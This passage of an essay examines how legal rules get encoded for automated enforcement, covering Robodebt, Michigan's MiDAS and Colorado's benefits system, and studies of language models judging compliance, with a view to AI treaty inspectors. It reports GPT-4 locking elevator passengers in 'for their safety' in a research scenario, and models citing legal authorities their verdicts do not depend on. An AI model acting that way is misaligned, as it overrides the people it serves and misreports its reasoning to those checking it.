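The ship formulas preserve most of the geometry and the order of events from the rules, but the people who wrote the formulas chose the limits on time and distance. Rule 2 fits neither category. Under it, following the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects good practice, so a ship can satisfy every formula and still be at fault. Rule 2 also permits departures from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so violating a formula is not always illegal.

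The 2021 formulas omit Rule 2. In 2024 Krasowski and Althoff added an emergency rule, but found that the regulations don't specify what minimizing the risk of collision means. They programmed three evasive manoeuvres that seemed appropriate and acknowledged that they could not verify these manoeuvres against the law.

Pedersen and colleagues encode Rule 2 as a requirement that protective zones around the ships never overlap. They tested their formulas on a ship that had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another, which means keeping its course and speed. On the stand-on rule, the ship scored −1, the worst possible result, when it turned to starboard, but +1 when it first sailed in a full circle. The formula permits manoeuvres once the other ship is within seven minutes, which may explain the +1.

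In this encoding, Rule 2 is one more test that a ship can fail. It cannot excuse a captain who broke another rule by turning to avoid immediate danger.

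## When a wrong encoding is enforced automatically

Researchers ran their formulas for the collision rules on recordings and simulations, so no captain lost a licence because of a mistaken formula. Welfare agencies, by contrast, have let software issue debts, penalties and findings of fraud.

Enforcement by software changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose a clause matters in 10,000 cases, and any one reader has a 5% chance of misreading it. If 100 officials divide the cases equally and read the clause independently, about five of them will misread it and produce about 500 wrong verdicts. If one programmer encodes the clause for everyone, there is a 95% chance of no wrong verdicts and a 5% chance of 10,000. The average is 500 either way, but the programmer's mistake is harder to notice because people in the same position all get the same wrong verdict, while the officials' mistakes give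 them different ones.

### Robodebt

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 bases income support on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when the person needs it. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments. An official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated it, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The scheme worked roughly like this:

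1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared to the department.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
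4. Wherever the average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the software recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back.

Consider someone who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly declares no income while on benefits for the other half. The annual total is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, and averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. At an income of $1,000, the benefit would be

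550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $100

The person received $550, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. With the 10% penalty that the department added to such debts, the demand comes to $6,435, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earned $2,000 in a single fortnight on benefits, concealed it and earned nothing else that year would average about $77 a fortnight. That is below $100, so the software would find no debt, although the person was not entitled to any benefit for that fortnight. The method works only if earnings are steady throughout the period. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense* points out that steady earnings are unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

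For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department treated the same mismatch as a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone, and from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

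Many people had little chance of disproving a debt. The demands went back up to five years, while the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

The online system also had ordinary bugs. For example, it sometimes counted earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names. Programmers could have fixed all of these bugs, but averaging would still have been unlawful.

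### Five years of legal warnings

The main error could be found without reading the code. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal Cabinet approved the following month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before.

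In 2017, after widespread public criticism, a lawyer in the same department advised, without citing any statute or case, that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the system's business rules that year and concluded that they accurately captured the law. Members of an appeals tribunal did cancel individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them.

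An outside law firm advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but its advice remained a draft. When a recipient challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero instead of defending the method. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government settled a second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. In November it stopped relying on averages alone.

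The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a settlement distributed about $112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion. The New Daily also reports that some of the people affected went without food or took their own lives.

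Deception helped keep the scheme going. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department during work on the Cabinet proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. It referred no one for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

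### Fraud without evidence of intent

In Michigan, a claimant commits unemployment fraud only if they knowingly make a false statement or intentionally conceal information. The penalty could reach four times the benefits involved. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how MiDAS determined fraud. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, so a missing answer was very weak evidence that someone had lied.

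Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Michigan's automated unemployment claims system flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state judged 93% of the findings it reviewed to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to decisions made by the computer system. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes a similar figure of 92% to the state auditor, but that figure covers people who appealed. It is a poorer guide to the whole group, since people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal.

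Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, or nearly 5,000 cases, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks. Robodebt made the same error, but Michigan also accused claimants of lying. The lower reversal rate may mean that staff caught some of the software's mistakes, but the two groups of cases may also have differed, and staff clearly failed to stop many findings based on averaged wages.

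The state auditor also found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people who said the agency had taken their money without due process could sue the state for damages. Later that year the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

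### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Robodebt and MiDAS each depended on a few bad rules, but Colorado's benefits system had hundreds. The state launched it in September 2004 after piloting it for only 20 days in a few counties. In *Technological Due Process*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008) reported that programmers had embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in the system by April 2007. She traced them through the notes for each software update.

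Some rules added conditions found in neither state nor federal law, such as income limits that led the system to deny Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer. Other rules left conditions out, so the system gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. Students who wrongly receive benefits have little reason to complain. Programmers also entered cost-of-living adjustments late, so the system kept applying old figures.

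County workers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but hundreds of thousands were still wrong. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for contrary evidence. Workers who spotted an error often had to enter fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

The system's problems have outlasted its original rules. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), by the advocacy group Colorado Center on Law and Policy, blames the system's programming for wrongful Medicaid terminations, some of them because the system failed to recognise that people had submitted their documents.

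### From "must" to "may"

Software can also become wrong if it isn't updated when the law changes. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments or other required tasks. Until April 2022, under the law, the government "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if an official found that they had persistently failed to meet these obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for instance, might not deserve to lose their income.

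The software stayed the same and kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that this had unlawfully ended the payments of 964 people before the employment department decided to pause such cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after that decision. No official considered the circumstances of these 1,009 people, though some might have lost their payments even if one had.

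The department had drafted the amendment believing it would support existing practice. Its policy team assumed the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. The agency that ran the payments asked about the removal of "must" but accepted the answer that nothing needed to change. Later quality checks missed the problem, partly because the technical tests compared the software with the department's business rules, which were equally out of date. External lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

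### Four kinds of encoding failure

These cases contain four kinds of failure, each of which could also occur in an AI treaty.

| Failure | Example | Possible treaty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proxy | Robodebt used average income in place of actual fortnightly income | An inspector infers the size of a training run from a site's average power use |
| Dropped condition | MiDAS found fraud without evidence of intent | The program omits an exception for defensive research |
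| Reversed burden of proof | Robodebt and MiDAS treated silence as confirmation | Missing logs count as an undeclared training run |
| Rule not updated | The Targeted Compliance Framework ignored the change to "may" | The program keeps an old compute limit after the parties raise it |

One system can combine several of them. MiDAS had the first three. The failure to update the Australian software also dropped a condition, the official's discretion.

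Different tests would expose these errors. Testing the program on a few invented workers with irregular earnings would have revealed the averaging error in an afternoon. To find a dropped condition, a lawyer has to check the code against each clause of the legal text. To detect a reversed burden of proof, a tester can give the program a file with no evidence and see whether it still finds a breach. An outdated rule still passes its old tests, so someone has to rewrite them whenever the law changes.

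### Whether people would have done better

Defenders of automation can reply that officials also misread rules, and that their misreadings are harder to find because they aren't written down. People can inspect a rule in code, and once someone corrects it, the correction applies to every later case.

Colorado's experience suggests that errors in automated rules are easier to count than errors by individual workers. Citron could count the wrong rules because programmers had recorded each correction, but nobody could compile a similar list of mistakes by thousands of county workers. A uniform error is also easier to undo, as when Australia could cancel a whole class of debts because they all came from the same calculation.

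But the Colorado figures don't suggest that the software was more accurate than the people it replaced. Their error rate for food stamp decisions was low, at about 2.9% before the launch. In 2005 the rate was 7.4%, compared with about 5.5% nationally. Some of the increase may reflect the disorder of a rushed launch, which would affect any new system.

Finding an error also did not ensure that anyone fixed it. Colorado took about two years to remove the unlawful limits for cancer patients, even though newspapers had reported the problem. Australian lawyers identified Robodebt's flaw before the scheme began, and the Ombudsman later examined its rules and approved them. Code makes errors findable only for someone who can see the rules, understands the law and has no stake in the answer, and an error stops only when such a person can force a correction. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt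 Scheme recommended that governments let independent experts examine business rules and algorithms, and consider empowering a public body to audit them.

Citron notes that people in Colorado could not tell whether a wrong decision came from a mistranslated rule or from a mistake about their circumstances. Robodebt's notices likewise did not explain how the software had calculated a debt. If an AI inspector reports only a "violation", the accused party also cannot tell whether any error lies in the encoded rule or in the facts.

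### From welfare claimants to states

States are much better placed than welfare claimants to resist a wrong verdict. They have lawyers, technical experts and their own records, and they helped write the rule. A claimant who has moved house may never see the letter, but a government accused of running a secret data centre would know about the accusation. It would probably challenge an obvious error within days, so a mistake as crude as averaging is unlikely to last four years.

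The incentives also differ. The people who designed Robodebt were not subject to it, and their department gained from every debt it raised. Treaty parties inspect each other, so if a rule wrongly flags violations at both sides' sites, both have a reason to repair it. If the error affects only one side, the other lacks that reason, as when American analysts overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests because of a difference in geology.

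In other respects, states are worse off. Australian and American courts could eventually order agencies to stop or pay, but many treaties give no court that power. A refund can partly make up for a false debt, but a government that has left a treaty or resumed a banned programme because of a false accusation may not rejoin the treaty or stop the programme when the inspector corrects its software. The danger is greater if a verdict automatically triggers consequences, such as a halt to chip deliveries.

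Repetition can also make a wrong rule look convincing. If an AI inspector mistakes a common kind of scientific computing for AI training, it might report 40 sites in one country. A rival government could count these as 40 separate violations and conclude that the country was cheating systematically, although one mistake caused all the reports.

The companies that operate those sites would be more like Robodebt's victims. They would not have negotiated the treaty, they might have to prove what their computers were doing years earlier, and they would depend on their government to contest the verdict. A government that wanted to preserve the agreement might choose to avoid a diplomatic dispute rather than defend an innocent company.

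## Language models that apply rules written in plain language

A programmer who encodes a rule has to replace its vague words before the program can run, whereas a language model can work with the words themselves. Someone gives the model the rule and a description of the facts, perhaps with instructions on how to interpret the rule, and asks whether the facts comply. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, write this as

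verdict = *J*(*s*, *T*(*C*))

where *C* is the set of rules, *T* a way of interpreting them, *s* the sequence of events to be judged, and *J* the judge.

A prompt can include every exception, the preamble and the word "offensive" itself, so nobody has to drop a condition because it is hard to program. But the model still needs some *T* to reach a verdict. In a program, the coder chooses *T* and a lawyer can find it in the code. If a prompt doesn't specify *T*, the choice depends on the model's training and isn't written down anywhere.

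For example, he and his colleagues put GPT-4, a 2023 model, in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety. It released them only after the researchers told it that some time had passed. The wording of the First Law allows this decision, but it also allows the opposite one, since locking people up can harm them.

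In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check library books against a new state law instead of having staff review each one, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The law banned school library books that depict "sex acts", using the definition in Iowa's criminal code. A model given only that phrase has to supply its own definition, and if the prompt identifies a book only by title, the model must also rely on whatever its training data contained about the book. A wrong answer could therefore come from misinterpreting the term or from wrong information about the plot.

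### How often models disagree about the same rule

He and colleagues measured how much verdicts depend on the model used. They took 56 principles from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 to guide how its model Claude responds to users, and rewrote each as a duty, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters each, then judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied. The test set contained 5,000 conversations. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of them and the five most disputed rules to all 5,000.

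The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy:

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of judges that return verdict *y*, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If three models find compliance and two find a breach, then

*D* = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

A 4–1 split gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, and a unanimous verdict gives 0. With two possible verdicts, the maximum is 1 bit, which requires an even split.

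For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, at least one model dissented in over 85% of the conversations. One required the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement that a treaty would cause, because many of the rules fit the conversations badly. For example, it is hard to say whether an answer to a user's request for a bread recipe recognizes a right to equality. He and colleagues point out that training methods based on such constitutions don't check whether a rule applies to a situation. Treaty drafters usually specify when a duty applies, which removes some of these cases. Words like "offensive" would still be a problem even when a rule clearly applies.

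On average, all five models also leaned towards broad interpretations of the rules. He et al. asked each model to judge the conversations under a narrow interpretation, which sticks closely to the text, and under a broad one, which follows the rule's purpose. When the two verdicts were opposite, they checked which one matched the verdict the model gave with neither instruction. The results varied by rule, with broad interpretations dominating for "minimize existential risks for humanity", while most models interpreted a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly.

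An AI inspector that interprets rules broadly by default might count defensive tools as violations of a ban on training for "offensive cyber operations", because those tools could help an attacker. The parties would not have chosen that interpretation, and they might not notice it until the inspector reported a violation.

### Interpretive instructions

An obvious remedy is to specify *T* in the prompt. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on methods that American courts use, including the narrow and broad ones, and tested them on the five rules with the most disagreement. For each rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no instruction.

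Many different instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced disagreement about the rule on humanity's benefit. A treaty body would therefore have to test its instructions on each clause, because instructions that work for one may not work for another.

Choosing an instruction also means interpreting the rule, because the narrow and broad versions can produce opposite verdicts on the same facts. The Vienna rules don't settle which version to use, because they give text and purpose no fixed weights. A prompt could quote Articles 31 to 33 in full and still leave the model to determine how broadly to read a ban's wording in light of its purpose.

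### Rewriting rules until the verdicts agree

He and colleagues also tried changing *C*, the rule itself. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as 12 judges by following each of the 12 instructions. The researchers picked the five rules on which these judges disagreed most. For each rule, they collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, which means at least four of the 12 judges dissented.

A smaller model then proposed ten new wordings of a rule, the judges applied each one to the difficult conversations, and the wording with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the improvement fell below 0.01. In a second version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of the form

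reward = (1 − β) × (1 − average entropy) + β × (1 − edit distance)

The edit distance measures how many characters changed, scaled from 0 to 1. β sets how strongly the reward discourages rewriting. The table gives the average entropy for the best revisions on the 5,000 test conversations, which the system had not used while revising.

| Original duty of the response | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
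|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
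| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95%, and most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. A bread recipe plainly meets the revised torture rule, but judges could disagree about whether it meets the original, because it doesn't oppose torture. A response that describes torture approvingly would break both rules, but an indifferent description might break only the original. The paper is inconsistent, since one passage describes the change to the torture rule the other way round.

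The same edit would have serious consequences in a treaty. The test-ban treaty requires each party to refrain from nuclear explosions and to "prohibit and prevent" them anywhere under its control. A revision that kept only the first duty would be easier to apply consistently, but it would remove a government's responsibility for private companies on its territory.

Entropy can't detect this kind of loss, because it is zero whenever all the judges agree, whatever they agree on. A rule that nobody could break would get a perfect score. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intent. The experiment also used one model in 12 roles, so it doesn't show that separately trained models would agree about the new wordings.

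### One question in nine phrasings

A language model's verdict can also depend on how someone asks for it. American judges often try to establish the "ordinary meaning" of a legal text, which is how ordinary English speakers would understand it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this, using 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one scenario, the task is to decide whether a policy that covers damage to a car's accessories covers the owner's claim for a satellite navigation system that was in the car during an accident.

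The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario, using nine phrasings. In some, they asked "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" or reversed the last words to "no or yes". In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B. The facts and the contract stayed the same, so a reliable model would give the same verdict every time.

Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine phrasings. Some models barely responded to the facts. Three each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the simplest question. The rate of "covered" verdicts from Llama-70B, one of the larger models, changed by more than 40 percentage points when the statement it had to agree with contained a "not".

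The figure of nine in 2,070 understates the models' consistency. The test included convoluted questions, such as whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, which people also find difficult. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same verdict under at least seven phrasings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Four of the phrasings produced two thirds of the minority verdicts. Even without those four, the models gave the same verdict under every remaining phrasing in only a third of cases.

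Purushothama and colleagues then compared the models with 1,338 people who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study. GPT-4 came closest to the human judgments. Its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people considered a loss covered. They also predicted the majority's answer in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for answering "covered" every time. The 83% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between yes and no.

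In one case that GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. The policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did, probably because paint isn't water. The question had drawn attention to the words "internal source", and a bathtub is arguably an internal source.

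### Judge Newsom's experiment

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, is a prominent supporter of the idea that models can reveal ordinary meaning. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a child was injured on a trampoline that a contractor had installed in a family's garden, and the contractor's insurance covered only "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, for example by planting trees or installing paths and water features.

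Newsom described the experiment in a concurring opinion, a judge's separate statement that doesn't bind other courts. Newsom argued that models should reflect how people normally use words because they learn from enormous quantities of everyday writing. They are also cheap, take context into account, and are easier to consult than a survey of the public. Judges already pick among dictionary definitions and seldom explain the choice, so Newsom recommended publishing the questions put to a model and its answers. Newsom found the idea ludicrous at first but ended up at "a pretty firm 'maybe'", as Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) quote in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked models about the phrase "physically restrained", which the court had to apply to a robber who threatens someone with a gun. By then the judge described models as a possible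 supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

Newsom also warned that models invent things, that they miss how people whose speech seldom reaches the internet use words, and that litigants may try different questions until they get the answer they want. When asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", ChatGPT described only a sled, although in some regions the word also means a woollen hat.

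Newsom drew on *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which the law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argued that models can help courts interpret contracts. In their view, the models don't need to be perfect, only harder to misuse than existing methods. Eric Martínez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real American cases, and concluded that models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that this result is compatible with theirs, but they apply a different standard, under which an error in every five or six cases is unacceptable for a judge.

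Critics object to the reasoning as well as the results. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, distinguish using a language from describing it. A five-year-old forms plurals correctly but can't explain what a noun is. Similarly, a model may have learned how people use "landscaping" but describe that use poorly when asked. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, showed that small changes to Newsom's questions could reverse the answers. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) adds that a persuasive opinion from a model does not show that it reached its conclusion by principled legal reasoning.

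The law professor Jonathan Choi tested the stability claim on five of Hoffman and Arbel's contract disputes by generating 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that the models' probabilities varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) replies that Choi should have measured how often the final verdict flips, because that is what matters in law. The objection is sound, since a probability of "covered" that ranges from 70% to 95% across paraphrases never changes the verdict, while one that ranges from 45% to 55% could change it often. But Purushothama and colleagues did count verdicts, and found that they flipped often.

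*Generative Gap Filling* also argues that users can measure a model's uncertainty to learn when to distrust it. For an AI inspector, this is perhaps the optimists' most useful argument. An operator could word a question about a suspected violation in many ways and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This check would miss an error only if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

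### What newer models do better

Both main studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, and more recent evidence shows large gains in consistency. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the multiple-choice exam for admission to American law schools. Leading models scored 97 to 99% whether they received no special instructions, were told to act as an expert or had to answer in a fixed format. GPT-5's scores under these three conditions differed by only 0.2 percentage points over 1,037 questions. However, the exam tests reasoning and reading, not law, and every question has an official answer. Changing the instructions is also a milder test of consistency than rewording the questions.

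*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* reworded legal problems written by experts, putting them in the language of a calm layperson and then of a distressed one. Three frontier models varied widely in how sensitive they were to these changes, and one was almost completely robust. An operator can therefore choose a model that handles rewording well, but has to test for this.

The closest successor to the insurance study is *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), by Dawson Petersen, Abhishek Purushothama and Nathan Schneider. They collected new human judgements on similar scenarios and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning before it answered. With reasoning, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in phrasing, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Schneider and Anastasopoulos likewise report that, in recent work, the best models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones but still sometimes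 give implausible answers.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on a treaty, using cases about Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression, whether a law provided for the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT 5.4 carried out these steps in roughly 90 to 100% of cases, even when the prompt didn't mention them.

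The study found that even when the model followed the steps, its accuracy reflected whichever outcome was more common rather than the legal test. Suppose the court finds a violation in 80 of 100 cases. A model that always finds a violation would be right 80% of the time and perfectly consistent, but it would wrongly find a violation in the 20 cases where the government had complied. Graders rated the completeness of the model's reasoning between average and good. Human graders were stricter overall than the language models that graded the same answers, so a system in which one model checks another may look better than it is.

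### Agreement is not correctness

Consistency and correctness are easy to confuse because researchers can measure agreement without deciding what a rule means. If a group of models makes independent errors, agreement is useful evidence. Suppose five models are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

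But if all five make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. The entropy of their answers is always zero, even in the 20% of cases where all five are wrong.

Patel and colleagues found signs of shared tendencies when they asked 26 models from six developers to put numbers on 25 legal uses of "reasonable", such as how many days a government may detain an immigrant before deportation or how much notice a landlord should give. Each model answered every question 20 times. About half of 500 human participants answered the same questions, and the rest gave the number they considered ideal rather than reasonable.

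The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, even though the word is vague. But they varied less than people's answers, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and corporations more than the human participants did, and their answers tended to resemble those of participants who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive. The models received almost no context and had to answer without giving reasons, so the results may not apply to a model that reasons at length about a detailed case.

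If models give governments similar latitude in treaty cases, they will miss the same violations, so consulting several of them will not expose the problem. Corbo sees a similar danger in all courts relying on one algorithm, even the most accurate one. In a comparable case, one wrong rule produced thousands of false welfare debts.

People's answers are also an imperfect standard of correctness. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compares models with laypeople on consent, fairness and legal obligation. It points out that earlier work mostly checked whether a change in the facts moved models' and people's answers in the same direction, and seldom checked whether a "4" on a rating scale means the same thing from a model as from a person. An inspector has to turn such a rating into a verdict, so the rating's level has to be right as well as the direction in which it moves.

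A compliance system can be stable and accurate in tests without applying the relevant legal text. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, built a system that scores documents from 0 to 1 against 13 legal instruments, including international treaties. It separated every compliant text from every non-compliant one, and its scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the questions. But the test used only 15 texts, all labelled by one person. The scoring model also never received the provision that a text might breach. The system divided the instruments into 847 passages but gave the model the same summary of three of them for every text. The model must have relied mainly on general knowledge from its training, which can be enough for clear cases but not for a clause whose exact wording the parties disputed in negotiations.

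Even when a model cites the correct rule, it may not have based its verdict on that rule. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on human rights cases and other legal material, and found that they often cited authorities that their verdicts did not depend on. If larger models behave the same way, an inspector's report could quote the right treaty article while its verdict rests on something else.

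A further difficulty is that many treaties have equally authentic texts in several languages. Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe an experiment from 2024 in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. The models' verdicts on the same sentence depended heavily on whether the prompt was in English, German, Russian, Ukrainian or Korean. The experiment tested only grammar and the models are now old, but it would be easy to repeat with treaty clauses. If a model acting as an inspector found a violation when prompted in English but none when prompted in Russian, neither government would have to accept the other's version.

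For most treaties, nobody can fully check a model's interpretations, because no authoritative answers exist. The European Convention on Human Rights is an exception, because its court has issued thousands of judgments that researchers can compare with a model's verdicts. In an insurance dispute, a survey of laypeople can approximate a term's ordinary meaning, but under the Vienna rules a treaty's meaning depends on more than everyday usage. Researchers could test whether the leading models agree on what counts as a "nuclear explosion", but they would have no official answer to compare with the result.

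## Disputes in which interpretation changed an agreement

Where no official answer exists, whoever gets to supply one has a power close to a legislator's. Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, made this point against the clergy in a sermon before King George I in 1717. He said the real lawgiver is "whoever hath an absolute authority to interpret" the laws, rather than the person who first wrote them. According to CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, Hoadly accepted only Christ as a lawgiver and denied that anyone else could make or interpret laws about matters of conscience. His opponents tried to proceed against him in the Church's assembly, and the king suspended it.

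Hart answered Hoadly in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, with a comparison from cricket. Players can keep the score themselves, but to end arguments they may appoint a scorer whose decisions are final. The score is then, in one sense, whatever the scorer says, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game, "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer can't make a mistake.

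Hart conceded part of Hoadly's point. In the debatable cases that make up a rule's penumbra, courts have even more power than scorers, because later courts follow their decisions. Players can tolerate occasional errors, but cricket could also turn into a different game, "scorer's discretion", if the scorer often ignored the rule's plain meaning and the players accepted the results. Hart did not say how many errors that takes, so a losing side can always claim that the game has changed, and the winner can reply that the scorer only made a choice the rule left open.

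### Lasers in a missile treaty

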